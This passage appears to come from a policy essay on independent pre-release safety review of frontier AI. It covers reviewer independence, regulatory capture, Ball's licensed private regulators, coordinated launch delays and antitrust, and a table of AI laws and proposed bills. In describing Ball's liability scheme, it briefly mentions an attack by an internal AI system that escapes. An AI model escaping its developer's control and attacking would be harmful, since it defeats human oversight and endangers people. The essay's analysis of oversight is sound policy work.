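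A month before the report, a panel blew out of the side of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted its bolts. That was a factory failure, so it offers little evidence about the people who check designs. The FAA described a case much closer to launch pressure in September 2025, when it proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for a series of violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a representative to sign off on a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the representative had found that the aircraft did not comply with the rules.

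The law did not end the pressure, but the representative had refused, and the FAA could treat the pressure itself as a violation without waiting for a crash. SB 53 forbids retaliation for a report, but it has no similar offence for pressuring a tester to change a finding.

The proposed fine was about 0.005% of Boeing's revenue for 2024, so it was unlikely to worry the company much. The FAA imposed a more serious sanction in 2019, when it stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft. It began to return part of that authority only in September 2025. A regulator can withdraw such authority only if companies need its approval. The Boeing case suggests that legal protection makes reviewers more independent, but not fully independent while the company sets their pay.

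### Who assigns and pays outside assessors

In the Gujarat trial, auditors reported more accurately when factories no longer chose or paid them. A similar rule for AI could require every frontier developer to pay into a common fund, which a public body would use to hire assessors and assign them to developers.

There may be too few assessors for this to work as well as it did in Gujarat. If a public body picks at random from only four, an assessor has a 68% chance of being assigned to the same company again at least once in that company's next four assessments. An assessor who might want a job there, or an easier next visit, would still have a reason to be lenient. Companies would also have a reason to influence who gets on the approved list.

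A company can weaken outside inspection by hiring the inspectors, as happened in American accounting. After the Enron scandal, Congress created a board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies, and funded it through a levy so that no audit firm could withhold its money. The audit firm KPMG then hired people from the board, some of whom passed on confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. KPMG staff improved the files for those audits before the inspections. The firm admitted this in 2019 and paid a $50 million penalty.

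Rules about money and careers can reduce regulatory capture. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that assessors might have to sell their shares in AI companies. The law could also bar people who recently worked in the industry from an assessing body's board and limit the proportion of its staff they make up.

These rules are part of a larger proposal in which a government commission would license private regulators to write safety standards and audit AI companies once a year. Companies could opt in, and in return nobody could sue them for harm caused by users who misused their models. The protection would not cover reckless conduct or harm from a company's own use of a model, such as an attack by an internal system that escapes.

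Ball expects companies to look for the most lenient regulator, as bond issuers may do with rating agencies, and proposes a collective penalty to stop them. If a regulator negligently ignores violations, the commission can revoke its licence, and every company it certified loses legal protection. Suppose the protection is worth $500 million to a company and a lenient regulator would save it $20 million. A company that cares only about money should avoid that regulator if the chance of revocation exceeds 4%.

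The threat to revoke a regulator's licence has to be believable, though. If three of the largest AI companies use the same regulator, revocation would expose all of them to lawsuits at once, so officials might hesitate. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and would reserve it for serious misconduct. Smaller penalties for the regulator itself would be easier to use.

Ball's scheme draws on Clark and Hadfield's proposal in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). In their version, every company must buy the services of a licensed private regulator, and the government sets the results that regulators must achieve. They hope competition will attract money and talent that government agencies lack. They also discuss credit-rating agencies and the 737 MAX as warnings about private review.

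For common harms such as fraud, a government could count incidents and penalise regulators whose clients cause too many. It could not rely on this method for catastrophes, because several would have to happen before it knew which regulator was lax. The market would be safer if the commission assigned regulators to companies, but this would remove some of the competition that Ball, Clark and Hadfield want.

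### Waiting together

All these measures leave a careful company worried that its rivals will launch first, and making every company delay together reduces that worry. Suppose a month's delay costs a company $40 million, $10 million in postponed revenue and $30 million from customers who switch to a rival. If every company waits the same month, the $30 million loss disappears. The reward that keeps a reviewer honest about a finding that would cause this delay then falls from $4 million to $1 million in the incentive model, with the same favour costs as before (*k* = 9).

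The saving applies only to the delay that all companies share. If the reviewer wants a second month for this company alone, the product side again stands to lose $40 million. A common minimum wait therefore helps with finding and fixing ordinary problems, but reviewers still need the authority to delay a launch further in bad cases.

Companies can't simply agree to such a delay among themselves, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they sell. A safety motive may not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' ban on competitive bidding, even though the engineers argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work.

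On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Similar public statements alone do not prove an agreement under American law, so the subscribers will need other evidence. But the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage even sensible conversations about safety.

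Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question on the subject opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is reasonable, because companies that meet to agree on a delay could also agree on prices, or define "frontier" in a way that burdens a new competitor.

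A delay required by law would avoid most of the antitrust risk, because each company would be obeying the government rather than a deal with its rivals. An intermediary could help with smaller matters. Ball suggests that a government body or licensed regulator could pass safety research between companies that would risk an antitrust case by sharing it directly.

### Which rules can stop a release

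As of early December 2026, no American law requires a developer to get approval before releasing a frontier model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals that would let officials block a release. The table lists them alongside the main existing rules.

| Rule | Status | Main duties | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; send the state summaries of risks from internal use; report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | None; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
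| EU AI Act and code of practice | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 | Write a framework and a report on each covered model; report serious incidents | No prior approval, but the European Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, September 2026 | Form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposal | Evaluation through independent organisations; no binding federal safety standards | Government could block a dangerous model |
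| MONITOR Act | Proposal | Evaluation through independent organisations | Release would require approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Meet government safety standards; admit government evaluators, who test models before internal or public use | Commerce Secretary could block a release |

SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law, though a company that breaks its own published framework can be fined. Kwon and Casper point out that officials receive summaries of the risks from internal models, not the underlying test data, and have no independent way to verify them. The law also leaves important terms such as "extensively" undefined. In Europe, a developer must reassess a model after a material change to its safety justification, but the developer decides what counts as material. A product team that wants to avoid another review can therefore argue that a change isn't material.

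Under the White House Accord, six companies agreed to form safety teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Because the deadline for hiring auditors comes a month before the deadline for the standards, a company that starts early could influence what a normal audit looks like.

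Of the three proposals in Congress, MONITOR would make approval the default requirement for release, so a developer could not release a model if officials did nothing. SAFE would intervene most in a developer's internal work by letting the government limit how fast its models improve and require meaningful human oversight of AI research. Most of SAFE's measures would start 18 months after passage, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halts almost immediately.

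None of the three would override stronger state laws. A coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate for this in a September letter, posted by ARI (2026). The coalition also asked for compulsory independent audits and for safety standards set by the government instead of the companies.

The companies have also been writing proposals, which gives them a chance to weaken safety review before it exists. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged a leaked October draft to be much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it already was. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's proposed framework was far more specific about overriding state laws than about thresholds, measurement methods or the institutions that would assess models.

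Anthropic's position became stricter in November, when Amodei called for government power to block releases and for compulsory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. Hashim's criticism of the October draft may have contributed to this, but the only evidence is that the criticism came first.

### The case against stronger review

A required approval can delay a safe and useful model. Fortune quotes David Sacks's warning that Amodei's approach would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". For example, if officials can review 10 models a year and companies submit 12, six will be waiting after three years, enough to occupy the officials for more than seven months. Meanwhile, defenders may lack a model that could find flaws in their software, and patients may wait longer for research that the model could speed up.

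Fortune's columnist answered the claim that regulation ends competition by pointing out that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000. That is a fair reply, but inspecting a kitchen is much easier than judging an unfamiliar AI model. More reviewers would help, and officials could also limit full reviews to models significantly more capable than earlier ones. Setting deadlines for the officials would be riskier, given what happened with drug approvals near the FDA's deadlines.

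Strict rules on independence can also exclude the people who understand the models best. Schuett notes that few candidates know both AI and internal auditing, and Ball expects private regulators to need some staff from the industry. A permanent ban on former employees would have kept Paul Christiano off OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Requiring former employees to sell their shares and wait a year or two before reviewing their old employer would remove much of the conflict of interest while excluding fewer experts.

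The objection about rivals is harder to answer. Sacks argues that approval rules would "handicap the U.S. relative to China, which will not adopt the same constraints". A country whose lead is much longer than the four months Gould and Bostock estimated can wait 60 days and stay ahead, but one with a shorter lead might fall behind a developer with weaker safeguards. Lifland shares this worry but thinks the United States probably needs an agreement with China, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead.

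A government could misuse a power to block releases, for example to punish a company for its politics. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements while the science of measuring these risks is so immature, but would still rather give the government this power than trust companies to weigh the risks of their own products. Published reasons and a quick appeal to a court would make misuse easier to challenge, though the company would still lose time arguing its case.
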